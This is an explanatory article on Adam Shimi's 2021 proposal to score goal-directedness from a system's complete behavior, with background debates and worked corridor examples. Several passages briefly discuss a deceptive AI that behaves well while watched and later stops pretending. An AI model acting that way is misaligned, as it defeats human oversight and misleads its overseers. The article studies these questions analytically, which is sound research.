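# Adam Shimi's behavioral sufficient statistics for goal-directedness

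## The question behind the proposal and the review it grew from

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behavior aims at some goal. The term comes up often in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, but it has no agreed definition. Much of the discussion took place on the forum LessWrong, whose index page for posts on the topic, *Goal-Directedness*, describes the property as "in need of formalization". On 11 March 2021, the researcher Adam Shimi posted "Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness" on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Shimi proposed taking a system's complete behavior, meaning what it would do in every environment and from every starting state, and scoring it against every candidate goal. The scores cover how complex the goal is, how widely and how fast the system reaches it, and how well the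 goal explains what the system does.

### Why researchers wanted the concept

Many arguments about AI risk assume a system with a goal. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that wrecks the world because its only goal is to make paperclips. Stephen Omohundro's argument about "convergent instrumental subgoals" also assumes a goal. He argues that improving itself will usually help a system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, so very different goals lead to some of the same worrying behavior. Several proposed remedies also concern goals, such as teaching a system the right ones or making sure people can correct them later.

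Between December 2018 and January 2019, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah published four posts asking whether advanced AI has to be goal-directed. If it does not, developers could look for less goal-directed designs, and some familiar disaster scenarios might no longer apply. But Shah relied on what he called fuzzy intuitions and did not define goal-directedness, so it was hard to tell what would count as a less goal-directed design.

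In *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*, Shimi (2020) examined what each of the main approaches to alignment would gain from a clearer concept of goal-directedness. People who inspect trained networks would know what property to check for. Researchers worried about systems that learn their own goals in training could ask whether their arguments still hold when a system has no goal written explicitly inside it. Shimi called this kind of clarification "deconfusion", a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's director, Nate Soares, explained it as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Either a mathematical definition or a good list of examples would count as deconfusion.

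Maximizing expected utility was an obvious candidate for a definition of goal-directedness, and Shah attacked it in his best-known post, of 3 December 2018. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each whole history of the world, based on how desirable it is. According to the "coherence arguments", an agent whose preferences do not fit together, such as one that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, will pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. A superintelligent AI would presumably not let people exploit it like that. The argument is that people can therefore model it as maximizing expected utility, which makes it easy to conclude that the AI pursues a goal.

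Shah's objection was that the last step fails, because any behavior whatever maximizes some utility function. Take any policy $\pi$, that is, any rule for choosing actions given what the system has observed. Now define a utility function over histories $h$:

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \text{ is a history that } \pi \text{ produces} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Any system perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else, because it always gets 1 and no policy can get more. This is true even of a robot that only twitches. We therefore learn nothing about whether a system is goal-directed from knowing that it maximizes expected utility, unless we also know something about the utility function.

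Shah expected that an AI with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write into a program has to be fairly simple. He objected to inferring goal-directedness from coherence alone, and Grace (2021) argued against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, two weeks after Shimi's proposal appeared. The construction itself is hard to fault, though, and Shimi and his collaborators found no objections to Shah's criticism of utility functions as a way to represent goals.

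### The literature review

Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman published their "Literature Review on Goal-Directedness" on 18 January 2021. They read the alignment literature and work from philosophy, psychology and neuroscience, picked out the recurring intuitions, and turned each one into a test for proposed definitions. They borrowed the justification from Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, who had suggested that intuitions are to philosophy roughly what experimental data are to science. On this view, a theory should agree with intuitions in the simple cases, and there should be good reasons for any disagreement. They did not endorse every intuition they collected, and whether intuitions were the right source of tests became a matter of dispute. They also left open whether goal-directedness is a continuum or something looser, in which some pairs of systems cannot be compared.

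Their first test, which follows from Shah's argument, is that the space of goals must be smaller than the set of all utility functions. The literature offered a few ways to shrink it. One is to admit only simple utility functions, which excludes $U_\pi$ in most cases because it has to encode the whole behavior. Another, from Richard Ngo, is to drop utility functions and build goals out of the concepts the system uses. That fits the intuition that "human well-being" is a goal and "pick actions that start with the letter A" is not, but nobody knew how to extract such concepts from a trained system, or exactly what a concept is.

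The second test is explainability, for which the main source is the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *The Intentional Stance*, he distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance treats the system as an arrangement of parts with functions, as when an engineer thinks of a circuit as logic gates and ignores the voltages. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. It is worth moving from one stance to the next when doing so makes prediction more accurate or easier. Hardly anyone can predict the next move of AlphaGo, the Go program, but anyone who assumes that it is trying to win can predict that it won't play terrible moves and will probably win.

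This also answers Shah. Everything *can* be described as pursuing a goal, so the question is whether that description explains its behavior better than a mechanical one. In *Agents and Devices*, Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg made this comparison in small simulated worlds, computing how probable each kind of explanation was for a given path. Going in circles came out as device-like, because a simple mechanism accounts for it, and heading straight for a particular zone came out as agent-like. From all this, Shimi, Campolo and Collman drew the test that a definition should supply goal-based explanations whose advantage over mechanical ones grows with goal-directedness. Shah, who read a draft, wanted a definition that would help him understand AI risk, and doubted that one built on explainability could reveal much about it.

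Generalization, the third test, was the least controversial. The more goal-directed a system is, the more it should adapt when its surroundings change. Psychologists and neuroscientists have spent over fifty years separating goal-directed behavior from habit, which is quick and automatic but inflexible. Goal-directed behavior takes over when a change makes the old habits useless. Shimi and his coauthors found no one who disputed the link between goal-directedness and generalization, at least for systems with some competence. A system that adapts well can still be unsafe, since it may carry the wrong goal from its training into new situations and pursue it capably there.

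The fourth test, far-sightedness, requires the timescale of a system's goals to grow with its goal-directedness. Almost all the support for it came from alignment researchers. Dennett and the neuroscientists would call a system goal-directed even if it cared only about the next few seconds. The review suggests that the intuition came from the dangers alignment researchers had in mind, such as an AI that behaves well now so that it can do something else later, which requires it to look ahead. Shimi's scores leave this test out.

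For the last test, the link with competence, the authors separated two things that the word usually covers. *Ideal accomplishment* is how far a system can get toward its goal, and *efficiency* is how fast it gets there. In chess, ideal accomplishment is the ability to win, possibly against a range of opponents, and efficiency shows in things like the number of moves the player needs. In the literature, goal-directedness requires only enough ideal accomplishment for the goal to show in the behavior. A bad chess player wants to win as much as a good one does, and on Dennett's account they differ in their beliefs about the game. Efficiency, however, should increase with goal-directedness, because the intentional stance assumes a system that acts rationally on what it believes.

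Jessica Taylor's "quantilizers" are a possible counterexample to the second half of that test. A quantilizer chooses at random among the top few percent of actions instead of taking the best one. The hope is that it will still accomplish its goal, without the side effects of all-out optimization. If that works, a system can give up a good deal of efficiency and still accomplish its goal, which weakens the supposed tie between efficiency and goal-directedness.

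The authors then checked several existing proposals against the tests. Dennett's stance did well on explainability and generalization and fitted the competence test. It did poorly on the first test because Dennett relies on the everyday notion of a desire and doesn't explain what a goal is. The larger problem was that it isn't formal. "Better explained" could mean more accurately, with less computation, or both, and people are quick to see intentions where there are hardly any. For example, users became attached to ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that mostly rephrased what they typed. The authors preferred a more formal variant, in which a system is goal-directed if utility maximization is the most efficient description of it.

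Kosoy's definition was fully formal already. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there is some utility function $U$ and some prior $\zeta$ (a starting set of beliefs about the world) such that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$ by those lights satisfies

$$K(\pi') \geq D_{KL}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + K(U) + g$$

Here $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, and the $D_{KL}$ term measures how far $\zeta$ departs from a standard universal prior $\zeta_0$. Roughly, matching the policy at its own goal takes a program at least $g$ bits longer than a description of the goal. Kosoy gave a short proof that when two policies have the same goal, the one with more goal-directed intelligence achieves more expected utility, so the definition fits the efficiency test closely. The definition has no term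 for far-sightedness and puts only a lower bound on complexity, so a policy that scores well need not be easy to explain. The authors still ranked it and the utility-maximization version of Dennett's account as the most promising.

### Defining first, computing later

Shimi's plan had two steps. The first was to define goal-directedness using only a system's complete behavior, with no limit on computing power. The second was to compute it for real systems. Nobody can observe a system in every possible situation, so this step has to use internal structure as evidence about unobserved behavior.

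A complete record of behavior contains everything relevant, but it is so large and loosely organized that a person looking at it would not know what to ask. Shimi's March 2021 post tried to condense the record into something people can read. It was a rewrite of a slightly earlier post, "A Behavioral Definition of Goal-Directedness", and kept most of its formulas, but changed the correction for goals that random action would soon reach. The main difference was that Shimi withdrew the word "definition" and offered the scores as sufficient statistics, which later posts would use to work toward a formal understanding.

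A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps all the information the data hold about a given question. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times to find out how biased it is and gets seven heads. If the chance of heads is $p$ and the tosses are independent, each sequence with seven heads has probability $p^7(1-p)^3$. There are 120 such sequences, and given seven heads, they are all equally likely whatever the value of $p$. The order therefore adds no information about the bias, and someone who knows only the number of heads can estimate $p$ as well as someone who watched every toss. The count is sufficient only for that question, though. Someone who wanted to check whether each toss influences the next would also need the order.

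Calling the scores in Shimi's proposal "sufficient statistics" is a strong claim, because it implies that once they are known, nothing else in the system's complete behavior could add information about how goal-directed it is.

### Behavior or internal structure

Shimi first argued for starting from behavior in a post of 8 June 2020, "Goal-directedness is behavioral, not structural". Shimi reasoned that people want the concept in order to predict things like safety, which depends only on what a system does. If goal-directedness depended on anything else, two systems with identical behavior could differ in it, and it would be a poor predictor. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that this does not follow, because goal-directedness might be a *cause* of behavior and therefore internal to the system, even if everything we care about is external. Wentworth added that alignment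 needs the concept first of all for humans, since "what humans want" already presupposes it. Shimi resisted making humans the focus but accepted the rest of the criticism, and kept the behavioral approach as a bet without a conclusive argument for it.

Ngo raised a different objection in the comments on the literature review. He had proposed six criteria for goal-directedness, including planning, self-awareness and sensitivity to large-scale effects. The review objected that these concern how goal-directedness emerges and are less useful for predicting what a system will do. Ngo replied that how it emerges is the more important question, for three reasons. There are no AGIs (AI systems with general, human-level abilities) to observe, so any forecast of whether they will be goal-directed has to be about how the trait arises. A deceptive system can behave well while people are watching, so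 observing its behavior is not enough. And if someone builds a dangerously goal-directed system, the developers will need to know what in the training caused this so they can avoid repeating it.

Shimi fully agreed with the third reason. On the second, he pointed out that he had always meant complete behavior, which includes the occasions when a deceptive system would stop pretending, and not only observed behavior. Deception therefore doesn't defeat the definition, although it makes the second step of the plan much harder. He thought the real disagreement was about the order of work. He wanted a definition before studying how training produces the property, while Ngo thought definitions and examples have to develop together. I think this answer weakens the first reason least, since a definition alone isn't enough to predict what training will produce.

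*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (Xu, 2021), published on 9 March 2021, two days before the sufficient-statistics post, proposed an alternative based on the system's internal workings. Mark Xu, who did the work at MIRI, started from an analogy with finite automata, which are very simple abstract computers. In a deterministic automaton, each input leads to exactly one next state, while in a nondeterministic one it may lead to several. Any nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts the same inputs, though it usually needs vastly more states. So inputs and outputs alone can't show which kind a machine is, even though its internal workings are definitely one or the other.

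By the same reasoning, a system is *mechanistically* goal-directed if its insides divide into a goal and an optimization process that pursues it. Xu reworked four of the review's tests to fit this definition. Explainability, for example, became a test of whether describing a system in terms of goals helps to predict its internal mechanisms. Xu dropped far-sightedness because a near-sighted agent and a far-sighted one may differ in a single parameter. Xu also conjectured that behavioral and mechanistic goal-directedness tend to go together: given complicated enough goals and varied enough environments, a system that behaves in a goal-directed way will have an explicit goal and an optimizer inside. But Xu considers the link loose, because different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. For example, a program that solves mazes may be searching systematically or may just have good rules of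 thumb.

Shimi thought Xu's conjectures were broadly right for systems that are competent and general enough, but he disagreed with the maze example. Two such programs would behave the same on the mazes used in training and testing but differently on others, so their complete behavior would differ. Shimi held that if they behaved the same on every maze, the internal difference would be irrelevant. This argument works better for the maze solvers than for the automata, which can agree on every input. Whether the automata's internal difference matters depends on what the concept of goal-directedness is for, and someone trying to change how a system is trained may well care about it.

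Shimi returned to the subject on 9 August 2021 in "Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux", describing much of his earlier writing on it as confused. He denied being a behaviorist, someone who does without mental states, and noted that Dennett ascribes beliefs and desires quite freely, based on behavior and circumstances. He still held, more modestly, that people worry about a certain range of behaviors and that nobody can yet say which behaviors belong to it. Mapping that range would be progress on either a behavioral or a structural approach, he argued, because even a purely structural definition would have to pick out structures that make a system act in certain ways. A commenter objected that a goal-directed system could adopt any behavior for a while to deceive. Shimi answered that it must eventually act in a goal-directed way to accomplish its goal.

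Shimi saw one way the approach could fail: the range of behaviors might prove impossible or too difficult to formalize. He said he had seen no convincing argument that it was. Four years later, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examined the behavioral and mechanistic approaches, found technical and conceptual problems in how each formalizes goals, and concluded that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively.

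## The formal setting and the scores for reaching a goal

### Environments, systems and goals

Shimi starts from a finite set of environments (Envs). Each one is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an artificial world with finitely many states in which the system repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action. "Partially observable" means that the observation may not reveal the whole state, and "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. In the basic version everything is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Every state is equally likely to be the starting state. The set of environments may be intractably large, but keeping it finite ensures that averages over it exist.

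A POMDP normally includes a reward, a number the system collects at each step. Shimi leaves it out because the aim is to infer the system's goal from its behavior. The system is a program, $\pi$, that takes the observations so far and returns the next action. It may keep a memory, but the scores don't use it.

A goal $g$ is a function that maps each environment to a set of states to reach. "Get to the exit" is a goal in this sense, even though the exit is in a different place in each maze. Joe Collman had suggested goals of this form in a comment on Shimi's *Focus* (2020), an earlier attempt to measure how far a system is directed at a goal. Shimi concedes that the form is limited but thinks it covers enough intuitive goals to be interesting. A thermostat, which Dennett was willing to describe as having beliefs and desires, fits the form badly because its goal is to keep a temperature steady,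 and no state completes that goal.

Shimi's post has no worked example, but two corridors are enough for one. Each corridor is a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from the left. A mark is on cell 5 in corridor A and on cell 1 in corridor B. The system observes its own position and the mark's. It can step left, step right or wait, and stepping into an end wall leaves it in place. Program R always steps right. Program S alternates between waiting and stepping toward the mark, starting with a wait. Two goals seem worth trying on these programs. The goal "marked cell" is cell 5 in A and cell 1 in B, and the goal "right end" is cell 5 in both.

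For each pair of a system and a goal, Shimi defines the *focus*, a list of four scores for complexity, generalization, efficiency and explainability. Each score is meant to lie between 0 and 1. In the 2020 post, "focus" meant a single number.

### Keeping goals simpler than the system

Without some restriction, Shah's objection to utility functions would come back in a new form. For any system there is the goal "end up wherever this system ends up", and the system reaches it every time, whatever it does. Shimi blocks this by admitting only goals that are simpler than the system:

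$$K(g) < K(\pi)$$

where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity. The obvious way to compute "wherever $\pi$ ends up" is to run a copy of $\pi$ in the environment and see where it stops. A program that does this has to contain $\pi$ as well as instructions for running it, so it should be longer than $\pi$ alone, and the limit excludes it.

The limit applies to the function, though, however it is phrased. "Wherever R ends up" and "right end" pick the same cell in both corridors, so they are the same goal and have the same complexity. This seems right, because if the place where a system ends up has a short description of its own, that is some evidence that the system is heading there. The limit only has to rule out goals that have no description shorter than a copy of the system.

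Whether "right end" passes the limit for R is harder to say. The length of the shortest program for something depends on the programming language, so $K$ is defined only up to a constant, which depends on the languages compared and not on the thing described. The constant hardly matters for long descriptions. But Gauvrit, Singmann and colleagues (2014) point out in *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* that it can be arbitrarily large, and that which of two short strings is more complex may depend on the idealized computer used. R is about as short as a program can be, so whether "right end" is simpler than R may depend on the language. In a language where R is simpler, R could not have "right end" as a goal at all. Checking the limit for programs like these therefore requires picking a language, and no choice is objectively correct. Gauvrit and colleagues get around this by running trillions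 of tiny machines and treating the strings that many of them produce as simple. The same method could be used for Shimi's limit, but the limit would then compare something a little different from $K$.

For large systems the constant matters less, but no program can compute $K$ for every input. Compressing a description gives only an upper bound. Shimi accepts this because the plan was to define the property first and deal with computing it later.

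The complexity score is $1 - 1/K(g)$, which maps $K$ into the range from 0 to 1. A goal that takes 10 bits to describe scores 0.9 and one that takes 1,000 bits scores 0.999, so nearly all interesting goals score just below 1. Shimi uses this score only to compare goals with similar values on the other scores, when someone wants to know which of them training is more likely to produce.

### Generalization and triviality

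Generalization is the share of starting states from which the system reaches the goal, minus a deduction for goals that are easy to hit by accident. With the notation slightly simplified from Shimi's:

$$\text{gen}_g = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{|\text{Envs}|}\sum_{E \in \text{Envs}}\left(\frac{\text{reached}_g(E)}{\text{reachable}_g(E)} - \text{triviality}_g(E)\right)\right)$$

Here $\text{reachable}_g(E)$ is the number of states in environment $E$ from which it is possible to reach a goal state, and $\text{reached}_g(E)$ is the number of those from which the system reaches one. Each starting state counts as a success or a failure, however long the system takes.

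Without the deduction, and counting only starts outside the goal, R's generalization for "marked cell" is 1/2, because it reaches the marked cell from all four of the other cells in corridor A and from none of them in corridor B. Its generalization for "right end" is 1. S's generalization is 1 for "marked cell" and 1/2 for "right end". Shimi's formula also counts starts inside the goal, which would raise R's figure for "marked cell" to 3/5, because one of the five starts in corridor B is already in the marked cell.

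The deduction, which Shimi calls triviality, is for goals like "be in any state at all", which every system reaches from everywhere. In the 2020 discussion, the idea was to give a goal less weight the more states it contains. But a large set of states can be hard to reach, and a single state can be one that every system passes through, so the 2021 version measures ease of reaching directly. It uses a system that starts in a given state and chooses every action at random, with equal probabilities. Triviality is 1 divided by the time at which this system's probability of being in a goal state first exceeds a threshold, `mix_thresh`. If the probability is above the threshold at the first step, triviality is 1 and cancels even a perfect record. Shimi avoided the more obvious measure, the probability that the random system *ever* reaches the goal, because it is 1 in many small worlds, such as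 a corridor where random movement eventually visits every cell.

Shimi wrote that he did not yet know how to choose or justify a value for the threshold, and asked readers for suggestions. The choice can change the triviality score a lot. Suppose the goal is "right end", the system starts on cell 4, and a run stops when it reaches the goal. The random system has reached cell 5 with probability 1/3 after one step, 4/9 after two and 14/27 after three. A threshold of 30% therefore gives a triviality of 1, a threshold of 40% gives 1/2, and a threshold of 50% gives 1/3.

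If the random system can leave the goal after reaching it, the probability of finding it on cell 5 never rises above 1/3 and settles at 1/5, so triviality is zero with a threshold of 50%. Shimi doesn't specify which of these he meant, or how to combine the times from different starting states into one figure for the environment.

The larger difficulty is that a system must succeed to score well. The literature review required only a minimal ability to accomplish the goal, so a bad chess player still counts as wanting to win. Under Shimi's formula, a player who loses from nearly every position scores close to zero for "checkmate the opponent". Generalization in the review meant adapting to changed circumstances, and a player can adapt to every move and still lose. Shimi had himself made the case for such players in *Focus*, subtitled "you are allowed to be bad at accomplishing your goals".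 *Focus* measured how close a system comes to the policies that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, would produce for a goal with varying amounts of resources, and those policies can be poor. The explainability score captures part of this idea, but anyone who reads generalization as a measure of goal-directedness will underrate systems that try hard and fail.

### Efficiency

Efficiency looks only at the starts from which the system does reach the goal. For each of them it compares two numbers of steps:

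$$\frac{\text{steps the optimal policy takes}}{\text{steps } \pi \text{ takes}}$$

Shimi averages this ratio over the successful starts in each environment, then over the environments with at least one successful start. A start in the goal would give zero divided by zero, which is a good reason to exclude such starts.

The optimal policy is the one that scores highest when each step outside the goal loses one point and the run ends at the goal. Shimi wants a single policy that is optimal across the set of environments, which affects what counts as a mistake. Commenting on *Focus*, Shah imagined someone who likes sweet things, tries an unfamiliar fruit and finds it bitter. The 2020 measure would have penalized this, since it compared the person with a policy that had prior information about the fruit. A policy that has to do well whether the fruit is sweet or bitter may also have to include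 tasting it, so the efficiency score need not penalize the attempt.

Several policies may tie for best overall but do better in different environments. Shimi then uses the one that gives the system the highest efficiency, which he interprets as comparing the system with the optimal policy most like it.

Using a single benchmark for all environments, however, can put efficiency outside the range that Shimi gives for it. Suppose the mark in the corridors is invisible and the system starts on cell 2. The best policy tries the left end first, which is one step away, so in corridor A it takes five steps to reach the mark. R takes three. R never reaches the mark in corridor B, but efficiency counts only successes, so R's ratio for this start is 5/3. From cell 3, going left first and going right first are equally good overall. Shimi's rule for ties picks the policy that goes left, even though the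 one that goes right behaves more like R. The chosen policy takes six steps in corridor A and R takes two, so R's ratio is 3. Averaged over all its successful starts, R's efficiency for "marked cell" would be 5/3.

When the mark is visible, the best policy goes straight to it and the problem does not arise. S waits on every other step, so it takes twice as long as necessary.

| Program | Goal | Generalization before the deduction | Efficiency |
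|---|---|---|---|
| R | right end | 1 | 1 |
| R | marked cell | 1/2 | 1 |
| S | right end | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| S | marked cell | 1 | 1/2 |

If efficiency were the only score, R would look more directed at the marked cell than S does, although the mark doesn't affect what R does. The generalization score corrects this. Shimi later gave a similar reason for keeping several scores, saying that any one alone would sometimes rank things in a strange order. The table also shows why each goal needs its own list. R and S have the same generalization when averaged over these two goals, so the average would hide the fact that R goes right while S follows the mark.

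None of the scores measures far-sightedness. A system can take ten thousand steps to reach a goal and still get the maximum score for generalization. Efficiency is a ratio, so a perfect score is the same whether the goal is one step away or a thousand. The review's test would have ranked a system with the more distant goal higher.

### Finding the goal that represents a system

Sometimes people want to identify a single goal for a system, for example because they fear that it is pursuing too narrow a goal. Shimi's tentative rule relies mainly on generalization, because a goal with a high generalization score points in the right direction more often. If one goal scores far above the rest, with something like twice the generalization of the runner-up, it represents the system. Otherwise the system has no clear representative goal.

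The rule works for choosing between the two goals in the table. R reaches "right end" twice as often as "marked cell", so "right end" represents R. By the same reasoning, "marked cell" represents S.

But the rule is supposed to cover all admissible goals, and there are many more of them. One is "cell 4" in both corridors. R walks through that cell from cells 1, 2 and 3 and misses it only from cell 5, so this goal scores 3/4 before the deduction. In the discussion of *Focus*, Michele Campolo had similarly noticed that in a long chain of states, a system trained to reach one state behaves almost identically to a system trained to reach the next. Shimi replied that it might not be possible to distinguish the two goals from behavior. If neighboring goals usually get similar scores, a twofold lead will be rare.

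Goals joined by "or" cause more trouble. Collman didn't want to say that a system focused on fetching bananas is fully focused on "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". In the corridors, R reaches "either end" from every start, just as it reaches "right end". Triviality is supposed to prevent this problem, but with a threshold of 50% it is too weak. The random system needs three steps to pass the threshold from cells 2 and 4, and five from cell 3, so triviality is at most 1/3 and "either end" scores at least 2/3. "Right end" can't score more than 1, so its score isn't twice that of "either end", and R has no representative goal after all. The complexity limit might exclude "either end", but we can't tell whether it does for a program as short as R.

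Collman's remedy was to include environments that separate the two halves of such a goal, such as one with no bananas and a chessboard where checkmate is one move away. Shimi liked the idea but objected that a larger set of target states would always score at least as high as a smaller one inside it. That was true of the 2020 measure. In the 2021 formula it holds only when the smaller goal is reachable too, because each goal's score includes only the starts from which that goal is reachable. In a third corridor with a wall between cells 4 and 5, the left end is still reachable from cells 2, 3 and 4, but R walks into the wall and stays there. Adding this corridor lowers R's score for "either end" to 2/3 before the deduction. Its score for "right end" needn't change if environments where that goal is out of reach don't count, though Shimi doesn't cover this case. With enough such corridors,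 "right end" would get its twofold lead. R's goal would then depend on which environments were in the set, and Shimi gives no rule for choosing them.

Shimi also left open what to do when two goals are far ahead of the rest, and whether goals have some hierarchy when none represents the system.

### Adding chance

Shimi used a deterministic setting to get the intuitions right, and briefly described how to relax it. In the stochastic version, the system's actions and the environment's next states and observations can be random, and some starting states can be more likely than others. The complexity score stays the same. The generalization score replaces the success or failure of each start with the probability that the system eventually reaches the goal, and the efficiency score replaces the numbers of steps with expected numbers. If the system has some chance of never reaching the goal, the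 expected number of steps is infinite, so the efficiency score would presumably have to count only the runs that succeed.

A program that acts at random also shows how little the deduction for triviality lowers the score. Suppose a third program chooses at random between left, right and waiting. It will eventually reach any cell of the corridor, so its generalization before the deduction is 1 for every goal that names a cell. For "right end", with a threshold of 50%, the deduction is again at most 1/3, so this undirected program still scores at least 2/3. Only its efficiency, about 0.1, shows that it is undirected, since it needs an average of 12 steps to reach cell 5 from cell 4 and 30 from cell 1.

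## The explainability score and its comparison with a simple model

### Systems that aim and miss

Shimi's *Focus*, posted on 3 June 2020, was about systems that pursue a goal but fail to reach it. People who call AlphaGo goal-directed often explain that if they assume it wants to win, they can predict that it will. But AlphaGo would consistently lose to AlphaZero, a later and stronger Go program. Shimi did not think these losses would make AlphaGo any less directed at winning. He allowed that some minimum skill may be necessary, since a player can be so bad that it becomes debatable whether they are trying to win.

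The 2020 measure therefore compared a system with many policies, not only the best one. Shimi gave a reward of 1 for goal states and 0 for all others, and took every policy that reinforcement learning could produce from that reward, including half-trained ones. By definition, all of these policies aim fully at the goal. The closer a system's choices are to those of some policy in this set, the higher its focus. For systems that don't act at random, the distance can be the number of situations in which the system and the policy choose differently.

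It is hard to decide which policies belong in the set. If no training were required, every policy would qualify, because any policy could be the starting point. Shimi suggested requiring enough training to update the learner's estimate for every state at least once. In the comments, Collman pointed out that a Go program that had visited every state would already be extremely strong, so this minimum would make competence a requirement again.

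Shah objected to the learning method Shimi had suggested, which was to use a single algorithm, such as SARSA, to keep the set well defined. In its basic form, SARSA keeps a table of how good each action is in each state, and experience in one state changes only the entries for that state. It learns nothing about states it has not visited, but Shah considered generalization a key feature of goal-directedness. Training on every state avoids this problem, but the trained policies then reflect information a real system could not have, as in Shah's example of the bitter fruit.

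Shimi answered that he had meant all reinforcement learning methods, including ones that learn a model of their environment and might generalize better. Shah replied that "all methods" would include one that outputs some fixed policy whenever the goal is $G$ and learns normally otherwise. If such methods are included, any policy counts as aiming at $G$. Shimi conceded that reinforcement learning might not be the right tool, though he still expected there to be some way to separate focus from competence.

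### Measuring the departure from a trained policy

The 2021 explainability score still uses reinforcement learning but measures distance differently. For a goal $g$, training uses the efficiency score's reward of -1 per step outside the goal. The resulting policy $\mu$ needn't be optimal, but its expected return must be $n$ times better than that of random action, to exclude policies with no direction toward the goal. Shimi did not know how to choose $n$.

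The score then uses the action-value function of $\mu$, written $q_\mu(s,a)$, which is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\mu$ from then on. At each step, the score compares the value of the system's action with that of the best action available. As Wentworth quotes it in the comments, with slightly simplified notation, the formula for the average deviation is

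$$\text{pred}_g(\pi,\mu,s)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\frac{\max_a q_\mu(s_t,a)-q_\mu(s_t,a_t)}{\max_a q_\mu(s_t,a)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action $\pi$ takes at that time. $T$ is the length of the run if the system reaches the goal, and an arbitrary time limit otherwise. A plausible reconstruction of the whole score, based on Shimi's description, subtracts the deviation from 1, averages the result over environments and starting states, and takes the highest average among qualifying $\mu$.

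Using values weights each mistake by how much value it loses. In chess, playing a move slightly worse than the best one loses almost nothing, while giving away the queen loses a lot. The 2020 measure counted differing choices, so it weighted both mistakes equally.

It is less clear that the score gives weak players the credit that *Focus* calls for. Suppose $\mu$ waits half the time, at random, and otherwise steps toward the marked cell in one of the corridors. It needs two time steps per cell on average, so when it is two cells from the mark, stepping forward is worth -3 and waiting is worth -5. A system that behaves exactly like $\mu$ therefore departs from the favored action every time it waits. The formula compares the system's actions with those that $\mu$'s values favor, not with $\mu$'s own actions. If $q_\mu$ instead means the learner's own estimates, a weak player with the same misjudgments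 could get a perfect score. That reading would suit AlphaGo's case better, but it is not the usual meaning of an action-value function.

### Competing with a simple program

A goal may predict a system well and still be a poor explanation, because something simpler predicts it just as well. Dennett's design stance covers such cases: nobody needs to give a thermostat desires to know when it will switch on. Shimi therefore added a score that belongs to the system as a whole and not to any particular goal. It considers every program $d$ shorter than some limit $C$ and records how often $d$ chooses the same action as the system, averaged over environments and starting states. The best of these programs sets the score, $\text{expl\_gears}$. ("Gears-level" is LessWrong jargon for a model that shows how the parts of a thing work together.)

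Subtracting this from the goal's score gives

$$\text{expl}_g-\text{expl\_gears}$$

which is meant to range from -1 to 1. Near 1, the goal explains the system much better than any simple program does. Near -1, a simple program does much better, and near 0, they do equally well or equally badly.

The two scores treat errors differently. The goal gets partial credit when the system's action is almost as good as the one the goal favors, while the simple program gets credit only for predicting the exact action. Shimi noticed that requiring an exact match makes little sense for some sets of actions. If a system chooses angles in steps of 5 degrees, predicting the neighboring angle is much better than predicting the opposite one, so he suggested using a measure of similarity where one exists. Even then, a difference of 0.2 between the scores is hard to interpret, because one measures lost reward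 and the other measures resemblance between actions. Orseau and his coauthors had avoided this problem by assigning a probability to both kinds of explanation.

The limit $C$ matters even more. If a program M always steps toward the marked cell, the goal "marked cell" explains it perfectly, so the explainability is 1. Counting only starts outside the goal, the program "always step right" predicts M at every step in corridor A and at none in corridor B, so it scores 1/2. If no program simpler than M does better, the difference is 1/2 in favor of the goal. But M is itself a very short program, and if $C$ is large enough to admit it, M predicts its own behavior perfectly and the difference drops to 0.

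Shimi required $C$ to be much smaller than $K(\pi)$, which would rule this out, but the requirement is too strict for tiny programs. R, which always steps right, is the clearest case of a system that needs no goal to explain it, and its best mechanical explanation is its own code. No program is much shorter than R, so there would be no mechanical explanation to compare with the goal "right end". To get the intuitive answer for both programs, $C$ has to allow R and exclude M, although they differ by only a few instructions.

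Large systems have the opposite problem, because a limit far below their own length can still allow a program that contains a description of a goal and a general procedure for finding the quickest way to it. Such a program would predict any system that pursues the goal perfectly, except where several actions are equally good. The formula distinguishes mechanisms from goal-seekers only by length, so it would count this program as a simple mechanical model. $C$ therefore also has to be too small for a planner that contains the goal, and Shimi gives no way of setting $C$.

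### Adding a constant to the values

Wentworth objected to the deviation formula itself. Adding the same number to all the action values doesn't change any preference, since the best action is still best by the same margin. But the formula divides by the highest value, so the score changes.

In this example, $\mu$ is the optimal policy and the agent is in cell 3 of corridor A, two cells from the mark. Each step subtracts one point, so stepping toward the mark is worth -2, and waiting, which adds a step, is worth -3. We calculated the deviations in this table ourselves, using the quoted formula.

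| Constant added | Value of stepping | Value of waiting | Deviation for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -2 | -3 | -0.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 98 | 97 | about 0.01 |

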